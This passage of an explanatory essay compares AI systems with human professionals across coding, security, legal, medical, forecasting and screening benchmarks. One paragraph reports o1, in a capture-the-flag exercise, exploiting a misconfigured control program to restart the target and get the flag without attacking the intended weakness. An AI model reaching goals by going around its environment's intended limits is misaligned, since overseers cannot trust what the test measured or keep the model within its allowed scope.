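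The tests a model writes for its own work can overstate how good that work is, even when the model doesn't cheat. In AppSci-Bench, agents wrote their own tests and used them to improve the systems they were building. Nearly two thirds of the attempts reached an almost perfect score on these tests, which had a median of only 7.5 cases. The systems built by Opus 4.8 improved by an average of 16.9 points on its own tests but by only 3.2 on Srivastava and colleagues' hidden tests.

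### Security exercises

Computer security has some of the clearest tests of success. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the organisers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a known weakness. Anyone who produces the flag has broken in, since it is practically impossible to guess. Larger exercises simulate a company network, where the objective might be to take control of a particular server.

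A flag doesn't show how it was obtained. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model (2024) describes an exercise in which the target computer failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model explored the network, found a misconfigured control program, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the flag. It never attacked the weakness the exercise was about. This was a false positive if the purpose was to test that one skill, but the same result would be a success for a real intruder.

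Human times to compare with the machine's are harder to find for security tasks. METR's contractors timed some security exercises, but these contractors had less experience than those on software tasks. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) has 40 tasks from professional competitions and uses the fastest team's time on each, which ranges from two minutes to almost 25 hours. That time is a useful guide to difficulty, but it doesn't measure how long a typical expert needs. The fastest of many teams may have been lucky or unusually well prepared. The time may also overstate the work involved, because competitors have many tasks to choose from and the clock may have been running for hours before anybody tried that one.

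Simulated company networks seldom come with recorded human times. They don't come from competitions, and an attack on one could take a skilled person days, so testers often rely on an expert's estimate of the time. A model that takes over the network has certainly achieved the objective. To say that it did so better than people, testers would have to hire professional hackers, give them the same starting access and tools, and time them all, including those who fail.

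## Professional work compared blind by experts

An experienced professional can read two legal memos written for the same client and say which is better. If the professional doesn't know which one came from a machine, many such comparisons can show whether people or machines do better work. This method suits work such as memos and sales presentations, which has no answer key and can't be scored by running it, as code can.

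### How GDPval works

The best-known comparison of this kind is OpenAI's GDPval. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how they built it:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US gross domestic product and picked the occupations with the highest total pay among those that people do mainly on a computer. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges.
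2. They recruited professionals from these occupations, who had 14 years' experience on average.
3. The professionals turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each has a request, usually with some files, and a finished deliverable by a professional.
4. Models attempted 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. Other professionals from the same occupation then read the request and ranked the unlabelled deliverables.

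One task is to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band. A grader can check that the drummer's monitor is at ten o'clock, as requested, but has to judge whether a stage crew could read the plan at a glance.

The professionals reported needing 404 minutes for an average task, and graders needed 109 minutes to review one for the first time, so checking the work takes about a quarter as long as doing it. Each model made three attempts at each task, and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At over an hour per comparison, grading one model takes about a year of full-time work for one person.

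In the first results, from September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports 70.9% for GPT-5.2, and *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 83.0% for GPT-5.4 three months later. The latest scores against professionals are from April 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

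### What ties do to the score

These figures include ties as successes for the model. If a model wins 30 of 100 comparisons, ties 25 and loses 45, it scores 55% even though it loses more often than it wins. The professionals would score 70% by the same rule. A score above 50% means only that the model lost fewer than half of the comparisons.

For GPT-5.2, OpenAI also published the share of clear wins, 49.8%. The model therefore tied 21.1% of the comparisons and lost 29.1%, so it was ahead. But the professionals won or tied 50.2%, so it would also be true to report that they matched or beat the model more than half the time. In a version without ties, GPT-5.2 won 61.0%, which is probably the fairest single figure.

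GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons and lost 15.1%. It must have won more often than it lost unless nearly 70% of the comparisons were ties, which is very unlikely given that GPT-5.2 tied 21% of its own. Chance can't explain the score. Even if each of the 220 tasks counts as a single observation, the 95% confidence interval for 84.9% runs from about 80% to 90%. The results for individual occupations are much weaker evidence, since a claim that GPT-5.5 does better work than lawyers would rest on five tasks.

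### How often graders agree

Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement by giving each verdict a number: 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders with verdicts *H*₁ and *H*₂ is

1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|.

Two identical verdicts count as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie paired with a win as a half. On average, human graders agreed 71% of the time. Coin tosses would agree 50% of the time, so 71% is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

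There are at least two ways to get that figure. In the first, one deliverable in every pair really is better, and each grader independently identifies it with probability *q*. Leaving ties aside, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.71,

which gives a *q* of about 0.82. A majority of three such graders would be right 92% of the time, so hiring more graders would settle most pairs.

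In the second, all graders agree on 42% of the pairs, and the rest are so close or so dependent on taste that each verdict is a coin toss. Agreement is then 0.42 + 0.58/2, which is also 71%. More graders wouldn't help, because more than half of the pairs have no better deliverable. The truth is probably a mixture of the two. Either way, one grader's verdict on one pair is weak evidence, but a large lead over 220 tasks is strong evidence, as long as the graders' errors don't all favor the same side.

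Disagreement among experts also affects how to interpret a model's losses. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables for Patwardhan and colleagues, they judged the model's work better after all in 23% of their ratings. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and catastrophic failures, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, made up roughly 3% of all ratings. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so just under 2% of its work would be catastrophic. A win rate counts these failures the same as minor shortcomings. The experts didn't rate the professionals' losing work in the same way, so it's unclear whether people make catastrophic mistakes more or less often.

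### Formatting, length and AI graders

Adding more graders doesn't cancel out errors that favor one side. In the first GDPval results, GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, while Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for layout and appearance and won more often overall. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Prompting the model to inspect its files before submitting them removed the squares and, together with some changes to the surrounding software, raised its win rate by about five percentage points.

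This matters, because a client who receives a report full of black squares has reason to complain. But the win rate rose even though the model knew no more about accounting or nursing than before.

The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Recognising a model could have led graders to mark its work down out of dislike or up out of admiration.

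Because human grading is slow, researchers often use a model as the grader. GDPval's GPT-5-based automatic grader agrees with people 66% of the time, five points less than people agree with each other. That gap is larger than it looks, because graders choosing at random would agree about half the time. If one deliverable in every pair is better, a person identifies it 82% of the time and the automatic grader about 75%. The automatic grader also agreed less with people about the strongest OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models often favor their own answers.

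Tests in law suggest that AI graders struggle most with substance. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, a 2025 paper on a Polish legal exam, compared marks from GPT-4o with those of a human examining committee. The two gave similar marks for style and language, but GPT-4o missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee found and hardly separated strong papers from weak ones. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, a 2026 survey, describes a test of a newer model, GPT-5.4, using legal work of three deliberately different levels of quality. Attorneys who compared the work in pairs achieved a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match, while GPT-5.4 achieved 0.38.

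The attorneys' own correlation fell to 0.15 when they scored the same kind of work against a rubric. This supports asking people to rank deliverables, as GDPval does, and is a reason for caution about tests that add up points.

Graders do much better when they have an official answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two people marked a model's answers to legal questions using the official answers. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.88. An AI grader matched the human verdict 88.3% of the time, and nearly all of its errors came from being too strict. The difficulty of grading therefore depends heavily on whether the answer is already settled, and law is not inherently harder to grade than other subjects.

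### A GDPval score without people

Many recent scores with GDPval in their name don't compare AI with people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks but compares models with one another and turns the results into Elo ratings. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro did the grading in an earlier version.

Claude Opus 5.5 leads version 2.1 with a rating of 1866. The scale fixes one setting of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, so under Elo's formula Opus 5.5 should beat it about 82% of the time. The ratings don't measure how either model would do against a professional, because no professional has been rated. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (July 2026) lists GDPval-AA ratings in its results table, whereas the company's earlier announcements gave wins and ties against professionals. One likely reason for the change is cost.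 Another is that when people win only 15% of the comparisons, further progress is easier to measure against other models.

### Lawyers and legal research

Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, has compared several of them with lawyers. Its first study, from February 2025, covered seven legal tasks, and LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the tools often performed at or above the lawyers' level. That study used an automatic grading system, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. The second study, on legal research, used human graders. Vals AI's *VLAIR* describes its design:

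- **Questions:** Law firms supplied 200 questions about US law, with reference answers.
- **Contestants:** ChatGPT and three specialised legal products competed with lawyers from a US firm who had experience of legal research.
- **Conditions:** The lawyers had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI. Neither side could ask follow-up questions.
- **Grading:** At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each anonymised answer. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

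The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the products scored 78% to 81%. The lawyers' accuracy was 71%, according to a participant's press release on Business Wire. The lawyers did better on four of the ten question types, mainly where the answer depended on context, on several jurisdictions or on weighing sources against each other.

Vals AI also reports that AI did better on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers did better, they led by an average of 9. These margins imply an average AI lead of about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the lead in the overall scores is between 5 and 9. The margins may compare the lawyers with the best product on each question. The overall scores are safer to use.

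Answer length may explain some of that smaller lead. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which sometimes lost points for leaving out elements of the reference answer. The lawyers also had fewer scores of zero than the AI products. A client who wants a quick and dependable answer might prefer the lawyers' work, even though it scored lower.

The choice of products could have affected the result in either direction. Vendors could withdraw before publication, so a poor score might never have appeared. But Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent, and their products might have done better. The answers date from July 2025, and current models are much stronger.

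Newer tests of legal and tax work don't necessarily include professionals. Artificial Analysis runs one with 120 private legal tasks, in which a single material fabrication means no credit. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, the best model passed only 10.8% of its attempts at professional tax assignments, where a pass means meeting 95% of the scoring criteria. The low pass rate may partly reflect strict scoring, since licensed accountants averaged only 37% on the month-end accounts described earlier, where one missed detail could also spoil the result. Tax accountants would have to do the same assignments to show whether they or the model perform better.

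### Doctors and written cases

Written medical cases are easier to score than legal memos because the final diagnosis is usually known. A doctor still has to judge whether an answer is close enough to it.

Access to tools makes a large difference to physicians' scores. In the Microsoft study mentioned at the start, physicians averaged 20% without search engines or colleagues. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 clinicians on 302 difficult published cases and counted an answer as right if the diagnosis was among the first ten on the clinician's list. Unaided clinicians got 33.6%, and a Google model working alone got 59.1%. Clinicians who could use search engines and standard medical references got 44.4%, which closed about two fifths of the gap.

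Published cases are often chosen because they are unusual. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues used ordinary patients as well as published cases in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, first released in 2024 and later extended. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians read the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department as they stood at three points in each patient's care. Two other physicians judged whether each answer contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it, without knowing the answer's source.

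| Point in the patient's care | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model was ahead throughout, but its lead over the better physician fell from nine patients at triage to two at admission. Even the larger lead is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about −4 to 27 percentage points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. Two physicians are also too few to represent the profession, and reading a record is only part of their work, which also includes seeing how ill a patient looks and asking further questions.

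Brodeur and colleagues found a much larger lead on five cases about what to do next for a patient. An early version of o1 had a median score above 85%, compared with 34% for physicians who could use conventional resources. The graders awarded points using a list of things a good answer should mention. As in the legal study, this method rewards thoroughness, and a busy doctor may leave out steps that seem obvious.

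### Poems and fiction

Experts can disagree with ordinary readers as well as with each other. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) showed non-expert readers poems by ten well-known poets and imitations by ChatGPT. The readers rated the imitations higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Telling readers that a poem was by AI lowered its ratings, whether or not that was true, so blind comparison matters here. Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked the imitations partly because they were easier to understand, which a critic might consider a fault.

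Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared the judgments of expert and lay readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. Graduate-trained writers and three leading AI models wrote short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. When the models were given only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, both for quality and for likeness to the author's style. Lay readers had no such clear preference.

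The researchers then trained a version of ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works, and the experts switched to preferring the AI passages. The odds ratio in favor of the AI passages was 8.16 for likeness and 1.87 for quality, where 1 would mean no preference. The AI's advantage was larger for likeness, which is the more definite goal because a reader can compare a passage with the author's books. But imitating another author's style for a few hundred words is a narrow part of a novelist's job, and no comparison of this kind has shown that AI writes better novels.

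### A smaller lead or a less certain one

AI's lead often looks smaller on work that is hard to grade, and grading errors alone can make it look smaller. Suppose a model does better work than professionals on 80% of tasks, and graders identify the better work 82% of the time, as in the first calculation above. The graders will prefer the model on only 69% of the tasks (0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18), whereas grading without errors, as with a proof checker, would give the full 80%.

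Random grading errors can move a win rate above 50% closer to 50%, but not below it. GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems at the 2025 student programming finals, as many as the winning team. At about the same time, it won only 37.1% of its GDPval comparisons in the version without ties. Correcting for the same rate of grading error would lower that to about 30%. The opponents were different, and some of the losses came from formatting that a better prompt could have fixed. Still, GPT-5 seems to have done worse against people on professional documents than on programming problems.

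About seven months after the first GDPval results, GPT-5.5 lost only 15.1% of its comparisons. On this evidence, AI took the lead in professional work too, though later than in contests. The 220 tasks have been public since 2025, so developers could have tuned their models to them, and some of the improvement may not carry over to new work.

Recruiting more graders reduces random error but not systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers or attractive slides. A bias of a few points could explain much of the AI products' lead over the lawyers, but it could hardly explain GPT-5.5's lead on GDPval.

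The comparisons also leave out much of the work that is hardest to judge, the same selection effect that complicates verifier's law. Graders rated 89% of GDPval's requests as well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their usual length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the task required. At work, professionals can often ask the client for clarification, but in GDPval neither they nor the models can.

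## Predictions scored by what later happens

Even experts can't tell whether a forecast of next year's inflation is right when it is made, but a year later anyone can look up the figure. Many other predictions, such as whether a patient will recover, also have clear outcomes that come later. Scoring a prediction against its outcome doesn't require a panel of graders, so taste and formatting don't affect the result. Luck matters more, though, because a careless forecast can turn out right and a careful one wrong.

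### Formulas against clinicians

Simple formulas were matching or beating people at this kind of task before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' judgement with fixed rules, such as adding up points, for predicting things like whether a prisoner would reoffend or a student would get good grades. Using professional judgement is called clinical prediction, and using a fixed rule is called statistical or mechanical prediction. In nearly every study, the rule did at least as well as the professionals.

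In one early study, a points rule predicted how patients would do after shock therapy markedly more accurately than the psychiatric staff did. The rule did better even though a staff meeting had rated the outcomes, which probably made the staff's predictions look better than they were. But the rule also relied on people, because many of the "facts" that went into it were psychiatrists' impressions of the patients. As *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) explains, Meehl asked whether a person or a formula should combine the information, and people often still had to gather it.

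William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in a meta-analysis published in 2000. Mechanical prediction was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and clinical prediction in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. On average, the mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate. In a later preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the share of studies in which clinicians did better at no more than 5%. A 10% advantage is modest, but a formula costs almost nothing to apply, so there is reason to use one even when it is only as accurate as a clinician.

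Psychologists offer several explanations. A formula always gives the same answer given the same facts, while a person's answer changes with tiredness, mood and the previous case. A formula can also weight each fact by how well it has predicted outcomes, whereas people tend to give too much weight to the most vivid ones.

Meehl allowed one exception. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but a clinician knows he has just broken his leg. The clinician should overrule the formula, because the fact is certain, almost decides the outcome, and isn't among the formula's inputs. According to the encyclopedia entry *Paul Meehl*, Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely have such facts, and so should rarely overrule a valid formula.

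Suppose a formula answers 75 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a clinician reverses 20 of its answers at random. About 15 of those answers were right and 5 were wrong, so the score falls to about 65. For the clinician to break even, half of the reversed answers must have been wrong, which is twice the formula's overall error rate.

### When experience teaches

Clinicians don't learn to beat a points rule even though they often have decades of experience, and poor feedback may be why. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments, where feedback is quick and accurate, from "wicked" ones, where it is late, missing or misleading. His best-known example is a physician who was famous for spotting typhoid before patients had symptoms. The physician felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease himself, and each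 new case seemed to confirm his skill.

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the intuitions of firefighters and other experts, had expected to disagree about how far to trust intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must contain stable regularities, and the person must spend a long time learning them from good feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts meet neither, so their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

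Late outcomes slow machine learning for the same reason. DeepSeek's model learned from about 5.3 million graded attempts at mathematics and other problems, but a presidential election happens once every four years. Some outcomes are never known. If a parole board refuses to release a prisoner, nobody learns whether the prisoner would have reoffended, so neither the board nor a model trained on its records can learn from the case. A formula can work with fewer outcomes than a large model because it has only a few weights to estimate, and a few hundred past cases may be enough.

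Politics is a good example of a wicked environment. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected cold war analysts disagreed about how the war was going. Tetlock then collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and found that crude rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, beat most of them.

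Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later gave forecasters conditions that were easier to learn from. In a tournament that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015, they asked thousands of volunteers precise questions that would be settled soon, and scored their forecasts regularly. The top 2% each year, whom they called superforecasters, mostly continued to forecast well in the following years. Superforecasters are now the usual human comparison for AI forecasting.

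### Scoring a probability

Forecasters usually give probabilities, so a single answer is seldom simply right or wrong. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% every time.

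The score rewards honesty. If the event's true chance is *q*, a forecaster can expect to score

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance, and no forecaster can avoid the second. When *q* is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% can expect a score of 0.16, and one who exaggerates and says 100% can expect 0.20.

A single question is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Before the 2025 Super Bowl, professional forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, gave Elon Musk a 78% chance of attending, and AI forecasters gave 20%. Musk didn't attend, so the professionals scored 0.61 and the AI forecasters 0.04, where lower is better. The professionals had reasoned, sensibly enough, that Musk had gone in the previous two years and often appeared at events with Donald Trump.

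Telling two good forecasters apart can take hundreds of questions. Suppose that every event has an 80% chance, Ana always says 80%, and Ben always says 70%. When the event happens, Ana's score is better by 0.05. When it doesn't, Ben's is better by 0.15. Ana's average advantage is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.01 per question, but the standard deviation is 0.08. After *n* questions the standard error is 0.08/√*n*, so Ana's expected lead reaches two standard errors at 256 questions. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the organiser would need about 500. If Ben were off by 5 points instead of 10, both question counts would be four times as large.

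In a tournament of 50 questions, Ben would finish ahead of Ana about 19% of the time.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test whose questions are all about events that haven't happened yet. Half the score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as stock prices and conflict records. The other half comes from "market" questions, taken from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price can be read as a probability.

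In 2024, about 40 superforecasters answered a sample of 200 questions and clearly beat the best language model (p < 0.001). They were still first in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put their lead at 0.017, or roughly a year of AI progress. It projected that models would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

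Specialised systems reached this level sooner. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that one such system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the same of several systems on the benchmark's main leaderboard. The best, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Its overall difference from the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and the same was true of the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p-values between 0.14 and 0.16).

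A high p-value means that the test found no clear difference, which can happen when two forecasters are equally good or when there is little data. The human data here are limited. The superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, and the newest models have answered none of the same questions. To compare them, ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty, so that a poor score counts for less on a question that was hard to predict. In the market comparison, the human score comes from only 57 resolved questions. If scores on those questions varied as much as Ana's and Ben's, the average would be uncertain by about 0.02 either way, which is more than the superforecasters' earlier lead.

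*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, disputes the parity claim. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the answer. The 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little, although they normally discuss questions in teams. Earlier experiments found that teams were more accurate. Good Judgment also suspects that the systems copy market prices, because GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

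The first objection is a good one, but the second explains less than it seems to. ForecastBench measures the difficulty of a market question by how far off the market price was on the day forecasts were due. On that scale, where lower scores are better, a program that only repeated the price would score about 0.077 on market questions, while the superforecasters scored about 0.060. A system can't outperform them just by copying the price, though it may well start from the price and make small improvements.

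### Metaculus

Metaculus avoids relying on an old human score by having people and AI forecast the same questions in the same season. Its professional forecasters, or Pros, have excellent records on the site and explain their reasoning well. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten Pros with the ten best of 173 AI forecasters, or bots, on 99 questions from the spring 2026 season about politics, business, science and other subjects. Wilson picked the ten bots by their results on other questions, so lucky guesses on these 99 couldn't get a bot onto the team. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts, which addresses Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts or discussions. Each team's forecast was usually the median of its members' forecasts.

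For a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the bot team's score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* is the probability of "yes" the bots gave and *h* is the one the Pros gave. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If the Pros gave the true outcome 70%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
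| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, and the interval beside it follows from the p-value of 0.935. The result is compatible with a small lead for either side. But the intervals for both 2026 seasons exclude a deficit near the 20 points of mid-2025, so the bots did catch up within a year.

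In spring the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 questions, which would be very unlikely by chance if the questions were independent. They still barely won on average, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The Pros also made more of the large errors. A user might therefore prefer the Pros for the better answer on a typical question, but the bots if avoiding large errors matters more.

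Individual results favour people more than the team results do. In summer, four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1 because of the weak ones.

Metaculus also runs an open tournament, the Metaculus Cup, with about 50 questions a season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen but cautions that these tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. The placings are also unstable. Only two of the people in spring's top ten were still there partway through summer,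 and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. There is good evidence that AI equals them, at least for specialised systems, but not yet that it beats them, except perhaps on dataset questions. On those, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July.

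### How much room is left

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit that chance imposes. For example, if an event's true chance is 80% and good forecasters say 75%, their expected Brier score is 0.1625, compared with 0.16 for a perfect forecaster, who says 80%. The difference is so small that even if a machine reached the limit, it would take more than a thousand questions to prove it.

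The weak point in this argument is the phrase "true chance". The chance of heads in a coin toss is 50% for everybody, but the chance that a party has won an election depends on what the forecaster has read. De Neufville describes Preseen's system reading Amharic results in documents from Ethiopia's election board to answer one question. A forecaster who does that replaces the original probability with one closer to 0% or 100%, rather than estimating the same probability more precisely. So machines could forecast much better than people on questions where the useful information exists but people don't have time to find it.

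AI models will gain less where the information doesn't help. In one 2026 test, leading models predicted the results of a sports tournament from briefing dossiers. Their accuracy depended mainly on how one-sided a match was, and it fell sharply in the closest matches, even though those had the most detailed dossiers.

### Leaks, linked questions and tidy questions

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so developers often test models on events that have already happened. The answer may then be in a model's training data or in a later article that the model finds. A fairly small leak can greatly distort the comparison. One leading model's Brier score was 0.102, which was 0.017 worse than the superforecasters' score. The model would have matched them if the outcome of one question in six had leaked to it.

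Filtering out later articles can still leave some models with an advantage. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, checked a sample of Claude Opus 5's searches in one such test and found no sign that the model knew the outcomes. But Opus 5's training data ended closer to the events than some other models' did, so it knew the political background better and could search more effectively. The company warns that this can distort comparisons between models. Live tournaments have less of this problem, since every entrant can look up recent news and the result isn't known yet.

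A sample of linked questions provides less information than its size suggests. If war breaks out, the same forecasters may do badly on questions about oil prices, share prices and the next election. If 100 questions fall into ten groups of ten, and score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, they provide about as much information as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 27, independent questions. Metaculus gives some linked questions less weight for this reason, but not those in its comparison with the Pros.

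Forecasters who are wrong about the overall pace of AI progress will miss on most questions about AI at once, in the same direction. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came in September, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90. An event with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so a single miss proves little, but Alexander says the same forecasters have underestimated AI every year.

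Organisers also need questions whose answers people won't dispute. Metaculus wrote its questions carefully but still had to cancel 30 of the 327 in its spring bot tournament. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench's market questions include whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, which is easy to settle but isn't the kind of question governments and companies pay forecasters to answer.

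Decision-makers often want to know what will happen *if* they do something. A question about crime after a police budget cut can't be scored unless the cut happens. Even then, nobody sees what crime would have been without it. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago. The institute is now trying the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows.

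### Breast cancer screening

A randomised trial can make that kind of comparison in the real world, because two large groups chosen by chance should differ only in how doctors treated them. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for an AI system that reads mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other group, the AI gave the images a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the images that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10.

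The trial therefore tested AI paired with a reader, not AI alone, against two readers. The pairing cut the number of readings by about 44% and found more cancers, 338 compared with 262.

Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers isn't necessarily better for patients. The researchers therefore also waited two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Interval cancers tend to be dangerous, and many are tumours that the screening missed. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, according to results published in *The Lancet* in 2026. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher.

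That is good evidence that screening with AI and fewer readings is about as safe as standard screening, but weak evidence that it is safer. Only 175 interval cancers were found among more than 100,000 women, so confirming a 12% reduction would take a trial many times larger. The trial also can't show how the AI would have done alone, or how much the radiologists added, because at least one radiologist read every woman's images.

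## Whether adding a person improves on the machine alone

Most studies of people working with AI, including the Swedish screening trial, don't test the AI alone. They can show that people do better with AI, but not that adding a person improves on the AI's own performance.

A stricter test than a contest between person and machine is to compare the scores of the person, the machine and the pair on the same tasks. Researchers call the result augmentation if the pair beats the person, and synergy if it beats both the person and the machine. If the pair does no better than the machine, the person adds nothing to the measured score, though they may still matter for something it leaves out, such as legal responsibility. Even a model that beats every doctor at diagnosis could gain from working with one who notices the few cases it gets wrong.

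### What the pooled experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the scores of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, human-AI pairs scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than the better partner alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average pair would score about 6 points above people alone and 2 points below the better partner.

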